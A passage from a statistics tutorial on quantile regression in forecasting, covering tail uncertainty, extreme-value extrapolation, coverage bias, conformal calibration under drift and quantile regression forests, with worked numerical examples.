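With 1,000 standard normal errors and $h$ = 0.1, about 80 observations lie within $h$ of the median line but only about five lie within $h$ of the 0.99 line. The density estimate at the 0.99 line is therefore very uncertain, and so is the standard error computed from it. A wider window includes more observations but averages over regions of different density.

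If the line is misspecified, the formula for $V$ is also wrong, because coverage varies with $x$. Arellano's fully robust version replaces $\tau(1-\tau)$ with the square of $\mathbf 1\{y_i\le x_i'\hat\beta\}-\tau$ for each observation. This gives valid standard errors for the best line, but they do not measure how far that line is from the true quantile.

The bootstrap doesn't require a window. It draws $n$ observations from the data with replacement, refits the model, repeats this several hundred times and takes the spread of the fitted coefficients as their standard error. In a time series, drawing single days breaks up runs of similar days and usually makes the estimates look too precise. Drawing blocks of consecutive days, such as whole weeks, preserves most of the dependence.

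Resampling fails in the far tail. A bootstrap sample includes the largest of the $n$ original outcomes with a probability of about 63%, so about that share of the bootstrap estimates of the maximum are the same number. Their spread is therefore a poor measure of how much the maximum would vary in new data.

### When only a few outcomes lie beyond the quantile

The normal approximation behind ordinary standard errors assumes that $k=n(1-\tau)$, the expected number of outcomes above the quantile, is large. *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) analyses linear quantile regression when $\tau$ approaches 1 as the sample grows. If $k$ still goes to infinity, the estimated coefficients remain approximately normal, but if $k$ approaches a finite number, they follow a different, usually skewed distribution that depends on the tail index.

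When there are no predictors and the upper tail is heavy, the ratio of the estimate to the true quantile behaves like $(k/\Gamma_k)^{\xi}$, where $\Gamma_k$ is the sum of $k$ independent exponential variables with mean 1. Suppose 1,000 outcomes come from the Pareto distribution with $a$ = 2, and we use the largest to estimate the 0.999 quantile, whose true value is 31.6. The normal approximation gives a 90% range from 18% to 182% of the true value, but the actual range is from 58% to 442%, and the median estimate is 20% too high. The second-largest outcome has the same total pinball loss at this level, but its median is 23% too low, so whether the estimate tends to be too high or too low depends on how the software breaks the tie.

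Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2009), in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, compared the extreme-value and normal approximations on 10,000 simulated samples of 200 Cauchy outcomes. The extreme-value approximation was much closer to the true distribution of the estimates when $k$ was 5 or 40, and the normal approximation was about as good only when $k$ was 60. They suggest dividing $k$ by the number of coefficients and using the extreme-value approximation if the result is below about 20 to 40. The Cauchy distribution has very heavy tails, so the normal approximation may work at smaller $k$ for lighter-tailed data.

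*Extremal Quantile Regression*, a later survey by Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), puts the threshold at about 15 to 20 for continuous predictors, in line with the rule of thumb for choosing quantile levels. It also warns about indicators that are rarely 1. Suppose 200 of 10,000 days are public holidays and τ = 0.95. About 500 outcomes should exceed the quantile, but only about ten of them on holidays, so the holiday coefficient is roughly as uncertain as a 0.95 quantile estimated from 200 days.

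To obtain valid intervals in the tail, the survey recommends a modified form of subsampling, which refits the model on many small parts of the data. The main change is to adjust the quantile level in each subsample so that the expected number of outcomes beyond the quantile is the same as in the full data. For example, about 17 outcomes should fall below the 0.01 quantile in 1,738 days, and the same number should fall below the 0.19 quantile in a subsample of 91 days. The errors in the subsample estimates at the 0.19 level then resemble the errors in the 0.01 quantile estimated from all the data. The method divides each error by the gap between two fitted quantiles, which removes the unknown scale of the tail. For time series, each subsample is a run of consecutive days.

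Chernozhukov and colleagues applied this to the daily returns of Citigroup's shares from January 2009 to November 2015. Their predictors were the previous day's gains and losses of Citigroup and two share indices, giving seven coefficients. The new 90% intervals closely matched the normal ones in the centre of the distribution. Below τ = 0.05, the normal intervals were often narrower, which suggests that they understate the uncertainty. At τ = 0.05 there are about 12 outcomes below the line per coefficient, so by the rule of thumb the normal intervals should be unreliable there. The theory assumes that extreme days do not cluster, which is doubtful in a financial crisis or during a shortage of electricity.

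Small samples also bias the estimates. Franguridi, Gafarov and Wüthrich (2021), in *Conditional quantile estimators*, show that the bias is noticeable even at the median and can become arbitrarily large in the tails. Part of this bias depends on the algorithm that computes the fit, much as the tie between the two largest outcomes did. Their correction averages two adjustments, one for the τ quantile of $Y$ and one for the $1-\tau$ quantile of $-Y$, so that the algorithm-dependent parts cancel. In simulations with 50 observations and uniform errors, the correction left no detectable bias. For small samples, they prefer exact fits to smoothed ones.

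### A line that fits the centre and misses the tail

Now suppose the data are unlimited, so that only the shape of the quantile matters. Let the outcome have a Pareto tail whose index rises with a predictor $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q_\tau(Y\mid x)=(1-\tau)^{-\xi(x)},\qquad \xi(x)=0.1+0.2x .$$

The table compares the true quantile at $x$ = 0.5 with the straight line that joins the true values at the two ends.

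| τ | True at $x$ = 0 | True at $x$ = 1 | True at $x$ = 0.5 | Line at $x$ = 0.5 | Line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.63 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | 3.98 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 11% |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 7.94 | 3.98 | 4.97 | 25% |

At the median, the curve would be hard to notice. At τ = 0.999, outcomes at $x$ = 0.5 exceed the line only a third as often as they should. The line with the lowest pinball loss would be lower in the middle and too low at both ends, so it would spread the error differently but not remove it. A forecaster who checks linearity at the median and then trusts the same predictors at τ = 0.999 would badly misjudge how often outcomes exceed the forecast.

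Taking logarithms fixes this example, because $\ln Q_\tau=-\xi(x)\ln(1-\tau)$ is linear in $x$ at every level. The fix is rarely this simple. If the outcome also contains a linear trend, say $10+5x$, the quantiles are not linear in $x$ on either the original or the log scale.

### Price spikes

Electricity prices in volatile markets, such as South Australia's, are usually moderate but occasionally very high. Suppose ordinary prices are uniform between 40 and 60 at every level of demand, and spikes are uniform between 500 and 1,500. As demand $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the chance of a spike rises linearly from 2% to 12%. The median rises only from 50.2 to 51.4. The 0.95 quantile stays between 59 and 60 until the chance of a spike passes 5%, at $x$ = 0.3. It then jumps to 500 and rises to 1,083 at $x$ = 1.

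If all levels of demand are equally common, the best line for the 0.95 quantile is about 49 + 1,183$x$. At $x$ = 0.25 it forecasts 345, although the true quantile is 60. A plot of exceedance rates would barely show this error. Outside the lowest 1% of demand, the line's exceedance rate stays between 2% and 6%, because no prices fall between 60 and 500 and a forecast anywhere in that gap has the same coverage. The data therefore provide the least information for correcting the forecast where its error is largest.

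An indicator for demand above 0.3 would capture the jump if the forecaster knew the threshold. Estimating the chance of a spike directly and combining it with separate models of ordinary and spike prices can be easier, because that chance rises smoothly with demand even though the quantile jumps.

A spike causes a different problem the next day, when it becomes a predictor. As the four-point example showed, the fit is robust to outlying outcomes but not to outlying predictors, because an observation's influence on the slope grows with the size of its predictor.

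For example, a sample might contain 100 ordinary days, with yesterday's price $x$ spread evenly between 40 and 60 and a median price today of 10 + 0.8$x$, plus one day with a price of 60 that follows a spike of 1,000. With Laplace's weights, the horizontal distances from a centre at 50, the 100 ordinary days together weigh about 500 and the day after the spike weighs 950. That one day outweighs all the others, so the median line has to pass through it. The slope drops from 0.8 to about 0.01, and the model forecasts roughly 50 whether yesterday's price was 40 or 60.

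Capping the lagged price at 100 reduces the weight of that day from 950 to 50. Applying the inverse hyperbolic sine to prices in units of 10 also helps, since the spike's distance is then 3, compared with a total of about 10 for the ordinary days. Either change discards some information about the size of the spike. If spikes tend to follow one another, an indicator for a spike on the previous day can restore the useful part of that information. Chernozhukov's theory similarly requires the predictors to stay within a bounded region. He suggests dropping observations outside it, though the model then applies only inside that region.

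### Extrapolating with a generalised Pareto tail

A forecaster who needs the 0.999 quantile may have enough data only for the 0.95 quantile. Extreme value theory connects the two. According to Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a large majority of well-known distributions share a property that resembles the central limit theorem. Above a high enough threshold, the amounts by which outcomes exceed it follow approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

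$$P(Y-u>z\mid Y>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $u$ is the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-z/\sigma}$.

The usual procedure begins with an ordinary quantile regression at a moderately high level $\tau_0$, such as 0.95, whose fitted quantile serves as a threshold that varies with the predictors. The forecaster then subtracts the threshold from each outcome above it and fits σ and ξ to these excesses, typically by maximum likelihood. To get the quantile at a higher level τ, we set the probability of exceeding it, $(1-\tau_0)(1+\xi z/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$, equal to $1-\tau$ and solve for $z$:

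$$\hat q_\tau(x)=\hat q_{\tau_0}(x)+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\hat\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\hat\xi}-1\right].$$

The result rises with τ, so quantiles within the tail cannot cross. Suppose the 0.95 quantile is 100 and σ is 20. The answer then depends on the tail index as follows:

| Tail index ξ | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 138 | 219 |
| 0.4 | 145 | 289 |

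With 1,000 observations, about 50 exceed the threshold. The large-sample standard error of ξ is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.17 if ξ is 0.2, so all three rows are compatible with the same data. This uncertainty in ξ hardly affects the forecast at τ = 0.99, but changes it by more than half at τ = 0.999. Lowering the threshold makes the estimate of ξ steadier by providing more excesses, but the approximation is worse further from the tail. A practical check is to repeat the calculation with several thresholds and see whether the forecast stays about the same.

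For heavy tails, a shorter formula due to Ishay Weissman multiplies the threshold by $((1-\tau_0)/(1-\tau))^{\xi}$. With ξ = 0.2 it also gives 219 in the example. But the result depends on where zero lies. If we add 100 to every outcome, apply the formula and subtract 100 from the result, the forecast becomes 337. The formula therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as insurance claims, better than forecast errors.

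In a linear model, one can extrapolate the coefficients themselves. If all predictor values share one tail index, the coefficients move in a fixed direction as the level becomes more extreme. Two moderately extreme fits give the direction, and the tail index gives the distance. Chernozhukov and colleagues did this for Citigroup, starting from the 0.05 quantile. For the day after a 5% fall in Citigroup's shares with the two indices unchanged, the direct estimate of the 0.005 quantile is a return of −17.5%, and the extrapolated estimate is −30.7%. Neither deserves much confidence, because the direct fit has only about nine observations below the line for its seven coefficients.

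At τ = 0.0001, the same calculation gives −133%. If these are simple percentage returns, the share would lose more than its entire value. Here the method multiplies the gap between the coefficients at 0.05 and 0.10, and any error in that gap, by more than 30. The scenario is unusual, since the indices tend to fall when a large bank does, but nothing in the formula shows that the forecast has become impossible.

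### Net load in Great Britain

Browell and Fasiolo's study of 14 British regions provides the most detailed evidence here on generalised Pareto tails. A grid operator that weighs the cost of reserve against the cost of a blackout needs very extreme quantiles. Browell and Fasiolo put the acceptable probability of running short at 0.01% to 0.25%, or roughly one hour to one day a year.

They forecast half-hourly net load a day ahead. An additive model estimated the expected value, and a linear quantile regression on its errors, using fewer predictors, estimated the central quantiles. In cross-validation, these quantiles were reliable out to the 0.025 and 0.975 levels in ten regions, but only to 0.05 and 0.95 in the other four. Beyond these levels they attached generalised Pareto tails with a constant shape parameter. The scale parameter was constant in one version and varied with wind speed,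 sunshine and expected net load in the other.

Below the 1% level and above the 99% level, quantile regression alone was not calibrated in any of the 14 regions. It gave the narrowest intervals, but they were too narrow. Both versions with Pareto tails were consistent with calibration, and the one with a varying scale gave narrower intervals than the one with a constant scale.

To measure the practical value, they calculated how much reserve an operator would hold if it covered the distance from the median to an extreme quantile. The benchmark took quantiles of past forecast errors and ignored current conditions. These are the changes in total reserve from using tails with a varying scale:

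| Quantile level | Compared with past errors | Compared with constant Pareto tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −18.0% | −24.6% |
| 0.25% | −16.5% | −3.2% |
| 99.75% | −19.8% | −0.8% |
| 99.99% | −25.8% | −10.8% |

The savings varied over time. For the lower tail, the varying scale gave a larger reserve than the constant one in 19% to 44% of half-hours, depending on the level. In one region with a lot of solar power, the constant scale would have given too much reserve before dawn and too little around midday, when clouds can change net load quickly.

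These figures compare amounts of reserve, not actual shortages, so they count as savings only if the extreme quantiles are right. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so in one region only about nine outcomes should fall below a correct 0.05% quantile and about two below a correct 0.01% quantile, often on the same day. Tail scores are just as noisy as these counts. The evidence that quantile regression fails beyond the 1% and 99% levels is strong, but the largest savings, at the 0.01% level, therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

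### Letting the tail change with the predictors

Browell and Fasiolo kept the tail index constant, and Chernozhukov's theory similarly assumes that the tails have the same form at all predictor values, up to a change of scale. The example with $\xi(x)=0.1+0.2x$ violates that assumption. With a single tail index of 0.2, an extrapolation would be too high at $x$ = 0 and too low at $x$ = 1, and the error would grow with the level. *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) makes the same objection to common-tail assumptions in general, and so lets the tail parameters depend on the predictors.

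Engelke and colleagues review several ways of doing this with machine-learning methods. One uses a random forest to measure how similar each past case is to the present one. It then fits the generalised Pareto distribution with more weight on the excesses from similar cases, so both σ and ξ can vary freely. Others use gradient boosting or neural networks. The Pareto formula is still essential, because an ordinary quantile regression forest takes its quantiles from past outcomes and so cannot forecast a value above the largest one in its training data.

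Instead of using excesses, some recent work divides the data into blocks, keeps the largest outcome in each, and fits the generalised extreme value distribution, which approximates the distribution of block maxima. The 0.999 quantile of a single outcome is the 0.905 quantile of the maximum of 100 independent ones, so an extreme level becomes a moderate one. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) weights the maxima with a random forest and reports good results in simulations with many predictors, some of them irrelevant. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) applies a penalty when estimating the same distribution. Blocks are awkward if the predictors change from hour to hour, because a block then has no single set of predictor values.

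More flexible models also need more data, which is already scarce in the tails. Fifty excesses are barely enough to estimate one tail index, let alone one that varies with ten predictors. A common compromise, used in the British study, is to let the scale vary with the predictors but keep the tail index constant.

Every method needs assumptions because, as Engelke and colleagues stress, regions without data contain no information. The extrapolation is reliable only if the excesses already follow the generalised Pareto form at the chosen threshold and continue to follow it further out. The spike example breaks this condition. When the chance of a spike is 2%, the outcomes above the 0.95 quantile include ordinary prices just under 60 and spikes above 500, and no generalised Pareto distribution has such a gap. A legal price cap also ends the tail abruptly, and a change in the cap makes old spikes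 a poor guide to new ones. Excesses can also cluster, so forty from ten cold spells may provide little more information than ten independent ones.

### Predictors beyond the range of the data

Extreme value methods for the outcome do not help if the predictors are extreme, as when a river upstream is higher than ever before. A straight line can be too sensitive to such values, as the lagged spike showed, while a flexible model tends to neglect them. Leroux and colleagues explain why by splitting the expected pinball loss into ordinary and extreme cases. If the predictors exceed a threshold on 1% of days, those days get a weight of only 1% in the expected loss, and this weight shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

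Their remedy, published in June 2026, fits a separate model to the cases with the largest predictors, those beyond a threshold. Both the fit and the forecasts for new cases beyond the threshold use only the direction, meaning the relative sizes of the predictors, and ignore their overall size. This works if, among very large predictors, overall size no longer affects the outcome's distribution. If the outcome grows with the predictors, it can be divided by their size before fitting, and the forecast multiplied by that size afterwards.

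The main assumption, regular variation, is that the pattern of large predictor values looks the same at ever larger scales. Leroux and colleagues tried the method on daily flows at 31 stations on the upper Danube, forecasting the flow at one station from the flows at the other 30. The target station sometimes stayed low while others flooded, which suggested that their assumptions might not hold exactly, but they report that the method still performed well. They forecast only the median, so they did not test the method at a high quantile, where both the predictors and the outcome would be extreme.

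With a single predictor, the relationship can become nearly linear again in the far tail. Engelke and colleagues describe a method by Gloria Buriticá and Sebastian Engelke that transforms the predictor and the outcome to each follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. For large predictor values, the median of the transformed outcome is then often close to a straight line, which the method extends beyond the data. They show that the relative error can be controlled up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

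## Why coverage falls short on new data, and how to correct it

A linear quantile regression can fall short of its stated coverage even when the true quantile is linear. About a share τ of the training outcomes lies below the fitted line, but a smaller share of new outcomes does, because the fit adapts to noise in the training data. This overfitting gets worse with every predictor added. Coverage can also fall when the process that generates the data changes after the fit, which is called drift.

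### The cost of each extra predictor

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the size of the overfitting effect. With $d$ predictors and $n$ observations, the coverage of a fit at an upper level τ is about

$$\tau-\left(\tau-\tfrac12\right)\frac dn .$$

At τ = 0.9 with ten observations per predictor, coverage is about 0.86, so outcomes exceed the forecast 14% of the time instead of 10%. By symmetry, about 14% of outcomes fall below a 0.1 quantile forecast, and coverage at the median is unaffected.

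The result assumes normally distributed predictors and noise that is independent of them and has a smooth density. It applies in the limit where $d$ and $n$ both grow while $d/n$ stays fixed and small. The older large-sample theory keeps $d$ fixed, so $d/n$ goes to zero and the bias disappears. In simulations with 100 predictors, the formula was accurate for small $d/n$.

On real data, coverage falls short as the formula predicts, but by less. On crime data with 100 predictors and 1,599 communities, linear fits at τ = 0.9 had an average coverage of 88.6%, where the formula gives 87.5%. Bai and colleagues also cut a medical spending data set down to five observations per predictor. Coverage fell to 87.2%, and it was almost the same, 87.0%, when they replaced the outcomes with artificial ones from a linear model, so curvature did not cause the shortfall. The formula gives 82% here, which makes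 the real shortfall less than half the predicted one. This may be because the predictors were not normal, or because the fitting routine stopped short of the exact minimum and so overfit less.

### Errors in the slopes and in the intercept

Suppose the intercept is right but the slopes are slightly wrong, so that the forecast is 0.5 too high in half of all cases and 0.5 too low in the other half. If the errors are standard normal and τ = 0.9, coverage is 96.3% in the first half and 78.3% in the second. The average is 87.3%, below the 90% target, because outcomes become sparser further into the tail, so raising the forecast by 0.5 adds less coverage than lowering it by 0.5 removes.

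Bai and colleagues prove that small slope errors always lower coverage at quantile levels above 0.75 if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the predictors are symmetric around zero, and the true quantile is linear. The spread of the noise may vary with the predictors, within limits.

An error in the intercept can go either way. To first order, their results imply the following changes in coverage, in percentage points, at τ = 0.9 and $d/n$ = 0.1:

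| Noise | From the slopes | From the intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3.3 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | −5.1 | +1.1 | −4.0 |

When the noise has a heavier tail, the fitted intercept is too high, which offsets part of the coverage lost through errors in the slopes. The total shortfall is the same across the noise distributions because the terms that depend on the distribution cancel.

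### Measuring the shortfall from a single fit

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated 300 observations for which the linear model was correct and fitted the 0.9 quantile. With one predictor, about 10% of new outcomes exceeded the forecast, as intended. The rate was visibly higher with 15 or 30 predictors, and with 90 it was more than twice the 10% target. The formula from Bai and colleagues gives rates of 12%, 14% and 22% for the three larger models.

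Leaving out one observation at a time reveals the shortfall but normally requires $n$ separate fits. Gibbs and colleagues got all $n$ answers from one fit by using the dual program, a companion problem that every linear program has. Its solution gives each training outcome a weight. The weight is τ for an outcome above the line, −(1 − τ) for one below, and somewhere between for one on the line. The weights sum to zero, as do their products with any predictor. Apart from ties, an outcome's weight is negative exactly when it would lie below a line fitted without it, so the share of negative weights is the leave-one-out coverage.

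For example, the 0.7 quantile of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150 is 40. The three lowest outcomes each have a weight of −0.3 and the highest has 0.7. The weights sum to zero, so the weight of 40 is +0.2. Because this is positive, 40 lies above the forecast made without it, which is 30. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore three in five, although four of the five outcomes are at or below 40.

The weights also give an informal derivation of the coverage formula. A fit with $p$ coefficients passes through about $p$ outcomes. If $p/n$ is small, the weights of these outcomes are spread roughly evenly between −(1 − τ) and τ, so their average is τ − ½ and a fraction 1 − τ of them are negative. All $n$ weights sum to zero, so $n\tau-p/2$ outcomes lie strictly below the line. Adding the $(1-\tau)p$ outcomes on the line that have negative weights and dividing by $n$ gives $\tau-(\tau-\tfrac12)p/n$.

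### Raising the level, shifting the forecast

The simplest correction is to fit at a more extreme level than the target. Inverting the formula gives a fitting level of

$$\frac{\tau-d/(2n)}{1-d/n},$$

which is 0.921 for a target of 0.9 with 20 observations per predictor, and 0.944 with ten.

This correction cannot raise coverage on new data above about $1-p/n$. Even the highest sensible fit, a plane with no training outcome above it, touches about $p$ of the outcomes, and each of those would lie above the plane if we refit without it. A target of 0.9 therefore needs at least ten observations per coefficient, and a target of 0.975 needs at least forty. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, adjusting the level restored 90% coverage only up to $d/n = 0.1$. The value 0.944 is at the edge of the range where the correction works, so it is only a starting point for a search that uses leave-one-out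 coverage.

The method also adds a ridge penalty, which reduces overfitting directly. For each penalty strength, it searches for the fitting level at which leave-one-out coverage matches the target. Several combinations of penalty and level usually qualify, and the method picks the one whose misses are least correlated with any single predictor. A penalty alone can also restore coverage, but it has to be stronger than is best for estimating the coefficients.

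A variant replaces the intercept with a chosen constant and refits the slopes, again with a ridge penalty. Another method, based on conformal prediction, adds the new case to the training data with a guessed outcome and refits the model. The forecast is the largest guess for which the new case's dual weight stays at or below a threshold. An earlier version used a random threshold, and in a simulation with five observations per predictor, the average forecast changed by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw. The new version fixes the threshold at the τ quantile of the training weights. It still needs extra computation for every forecast, while the other two corrections need no more computation at forecast time than an ordinary regression.

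Gibbs and colleagues compared 90% prediction intervals on two real data sets, using 400 communities to predict crime rates and 200 news articles to predict how often readers shared them. As they added predictors, up to 99 for crime and 55 for news, ordinary quantile regression covered too few outcomes. All the corrected methods reached about 90%. The adjusted level and the shifted constant gave the shortest intervals, while the random-threshold method gave intervals up to twice as long as the adjusted level did. The two threshold methods had the misses least related to the predictors. The choice therefore depends on whether short intervals matter more than even coverage across predictor values. The data were split at random, so these results do not measure how well any of the methods works under drift.

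### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, proposed a correction that works with any quantile model, however badly it overfits. For intervals with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, it has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training part and a calibration part with $m$ cases.
2. Fit the lower and upper quantiles on the training part.
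3. Give each calibration case a score, the larger of (lower forecast − outcome) and (outcome − upper forecast). The score is positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is strictly inside.
4. Sort the scores, take the one with rank $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up, and move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

Suppose the baker has 80% intervals for demand and nine calibration days. If a day's interval is 20 to 40 and customers ask for 43 loaves, the score is 3. If they ask for 36, it is −4. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 7. Six are negative, so only six of the nine outcomes are inside their intervals. The required rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 3, so an interval of 20 to 40 for a new day widens to 17 to 43. If the original intervals had been too wide, the chosen score would have been negative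 and the intervals would have shrunk.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 80%. In general, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer the required rank exceeds $m$.

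On average over 11 data sets, neural networks trained with the pinball loss covered 88.5% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. The conformal version covered 90.05% with intervals 6% shorter, partly because Romano and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels they fitted the networks at. Using a single score to correct both ends of the interval can leave all the misses on one side, which matters to a grid operator who buys upward and downward reserves separately. Correcting each end with its own scores prevents this, but it lengthened the intervals from 1.40 to 1.58 times the average outcome.

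The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Setting data aside for calibration also leaves fewer observations for the fit, which worsens overfitting, although the correction then restores average coverage. The leave-one-out methods avoid this loss of fitting data.

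The guarantee also doesn't apply separately at each value of the predictors. The flat line through the parabola data already has 90% coverage on average, so a conformal correction would leave it almost unchanged, and coverage at the ends of the range would still be 41%. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) shows that coverage approaches the target level at each value of the predictors as the data grow, if the underlying quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles.

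### Drift and adaptive updating

Time series are rarely exchangeable. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) report that the yearly median of British day-ahead prices varied by about £18 per megawatt-hour from 2023 to 2025, while the yearly maximum rose from £260 to £620. The number of hours above £200 rose from 30 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. Calibration data from calmer months give too small a correction for a year like 2025.

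Drift can also raise coverage. If the spread of normally distributed errors shrinks by 20% after the fit, the coverage of a 0.9 quantile rises to 94.5%, and if it grows by 25%, coverage falls to 84.7%. Shifts in the level of the outcome reduce coverage on average, even when upward and downward shifts are equally common, for the same reason slope errors do.

An obvious response is to recompute the conformal correction regularly from recent forecast errors. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, also changes the level at which the correction is taken. Let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate used to build the interval at time $t$, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

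$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

With a target miss rate of α = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss offsets nine successes, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

For any data sequence, the average miss rate over $T$ periods differs from α by at most $(\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With daily data and γ = 0.005, this bound is 50 percentage points after one year and 5 points after ten. With γ = 0.05, it is 5 points after one year, but three misses in a row then take $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero, which makes the interval infinitely wide. Infinite intervals also occur in practice. On half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports an infinite average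 width but an ordinary median width for DtACI, a later version that adapts its own step size.

Gibbs and Candès tested the original method on the volatility of 12 shares. Coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae collapsed during the 2008 crisis when the level was fixed, but with adaptive updating, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance alone. A two-year average can still hide several weeks of poor coverage at the start of a crisis, because the method adjusts only after misses.

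When the data aren't drifting, holding average coverage very close to the target makes individual intervals less accurate. Over 1,000 periods, the miss rate of perfect 90% intervals varies around 10% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. A method that forces the average closer than that has to offset chance by making later intervals too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a method can keep the gap between average and target coverage over $T$ periods below a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$, the rate at which chance variation shrinks, on any data and still learn as fast as ordinary conformal prediction on stable data. They also prove that any faster guaranteed rate makes coverage in individual periods less accurate. Adaptive updating with a constant step guarantees a faster rate, so it has this drawback.

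Average coverage is also little help in choosing an updating rule. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 versions of a rule that adjusts intervals using the latest miss, the accumulated misses and a forecast of the next error. In a simulation, every version covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but the widths of the intervals differed. After an abrupt change, a fast rule can restore coverage quickly and then oscillate, while a slow one can leave intervals too narrow for a long time.

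Simple recalibration is hard to outperform when changes are gradual. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) compared methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series. Adaptive updating and a rolling conformal correction with a separate calibration for each horizon both reached 90% coverage, but the rolling correction had better interval scores. The comparison used one forecasting model and default settings, which may have disadvantaged adaptive updating.

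None of these updates can help the model predict when prices will spike. Agrawal and O'Sullivan recalibrated a neural network's 90% intervals for 2025, using either a fixed correction from late 2024 or a rolling one from the latest 60 days. Overall coverage returned to about 90%, but in hours when the price was above £200 it rose only from 12% to 19%. Part of that shortfall comes from selecting hours by their outcome, but another model in the study covered 71% of the same hours, so the predictors contained useful warning signs.

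### Telling drift from overfitting

Overfitting and drift both cause too many misses on new data, but their remedies conflict, because a longer training window reduces overfitting and can worsen the effect of drift. Leave-one-out coverage within the training window helps to tell them apart, because it reflects overfitting but little of the drift that comes later.

Suppose a forecaster fits the 0.9 quantile to 500 days of data with 25 predictors. The formula gives 88% coverage, and leave-one-out coverage is also 88%, but coverage over the following year is 80%. Overfitting then explains 2 points of the shortfall, and something else explains the other 8. Those 8 points are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error over 365 independent days is about 2 points. To reduce them, the forecaster can refit more often or shorten the window. A penalty would mainly help with the 2 points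 from overfitting.

With daily data, holding out whole weeks is safer than holding out single days, because neighbouring days share much of their noise. Plotting coverage against the time since the last refit helps distinguish overfitting from drift, because a shortfall from overfitting is present from the first day and one from drift tends to grow. A curved quantile can look like drift if the predictors move into a range where the line fits badly. In that case the exceedance rate at a given temperature or level of demand stays the same from year to year, and changing the model's shape would help more than adding newer data.

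## How linear quantile regression compares with flexible models in forecasting

Forests, boosted trees and neural networks can find curves and interactions that a linear model misses unless someone adds the right terms, but they also fit noise more easily. In forecasting comparisons, the difference in pinball loss is often only a few per cent, and the flexible model does not always have the lower loss.

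### How the flexible models produce quantiles

A decision tree sorts the training cases into small groups called leaves through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 20 degrees. A random forest grows hundreds of trees on slightly different samples of the data and averages their forecasts of the mean. Nicolai Meinshausen adapted random forests to quantiles in 2006.

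To forecast a new case with predictors $x$, a quantile regression forest finds the leaf that the case belongs to in each tree. If the leaf contains $s$ training outcomes, each of them gets a weight of $1/s$ and all other outcomes get zero. Averaging the weights over all trees gives $w_i(x)$, the weight of outcome $i$, and the estimated distribution function is

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{y_i\le y\}.$$

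The forecast at level τ is the smallest $y$ at which this function reaches τ.

Suppose the baker has a forest of two trees. The coming Saturday shares a leaf with the outcomes 30, 34, 42 and 60 in the first tree, and with 34 and 42 in the second. The average weights are 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, so the running total is 0.125 at 30 loaves, 0.5 at 34, 0.875 at 42 and 1 at 60. The median forecast is 34, the 0.75 quantile is 42 and the 0.9 quantile is 60. The 0.999 quantile is also 60, because a forest cannot forecast more than the largest outcome in its training data. A linear model can, which helps if demand keeps growing but can make its forecasts too high if demand levels off.

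A single quantile regression forest can estimate quantiles at every level, and they cannot cross because they all come from one distribution function. The standard algorithm never uses the pinball loss, though. It splits the data to separate cases with different means, so it can miss a predictor that affects only the spread.

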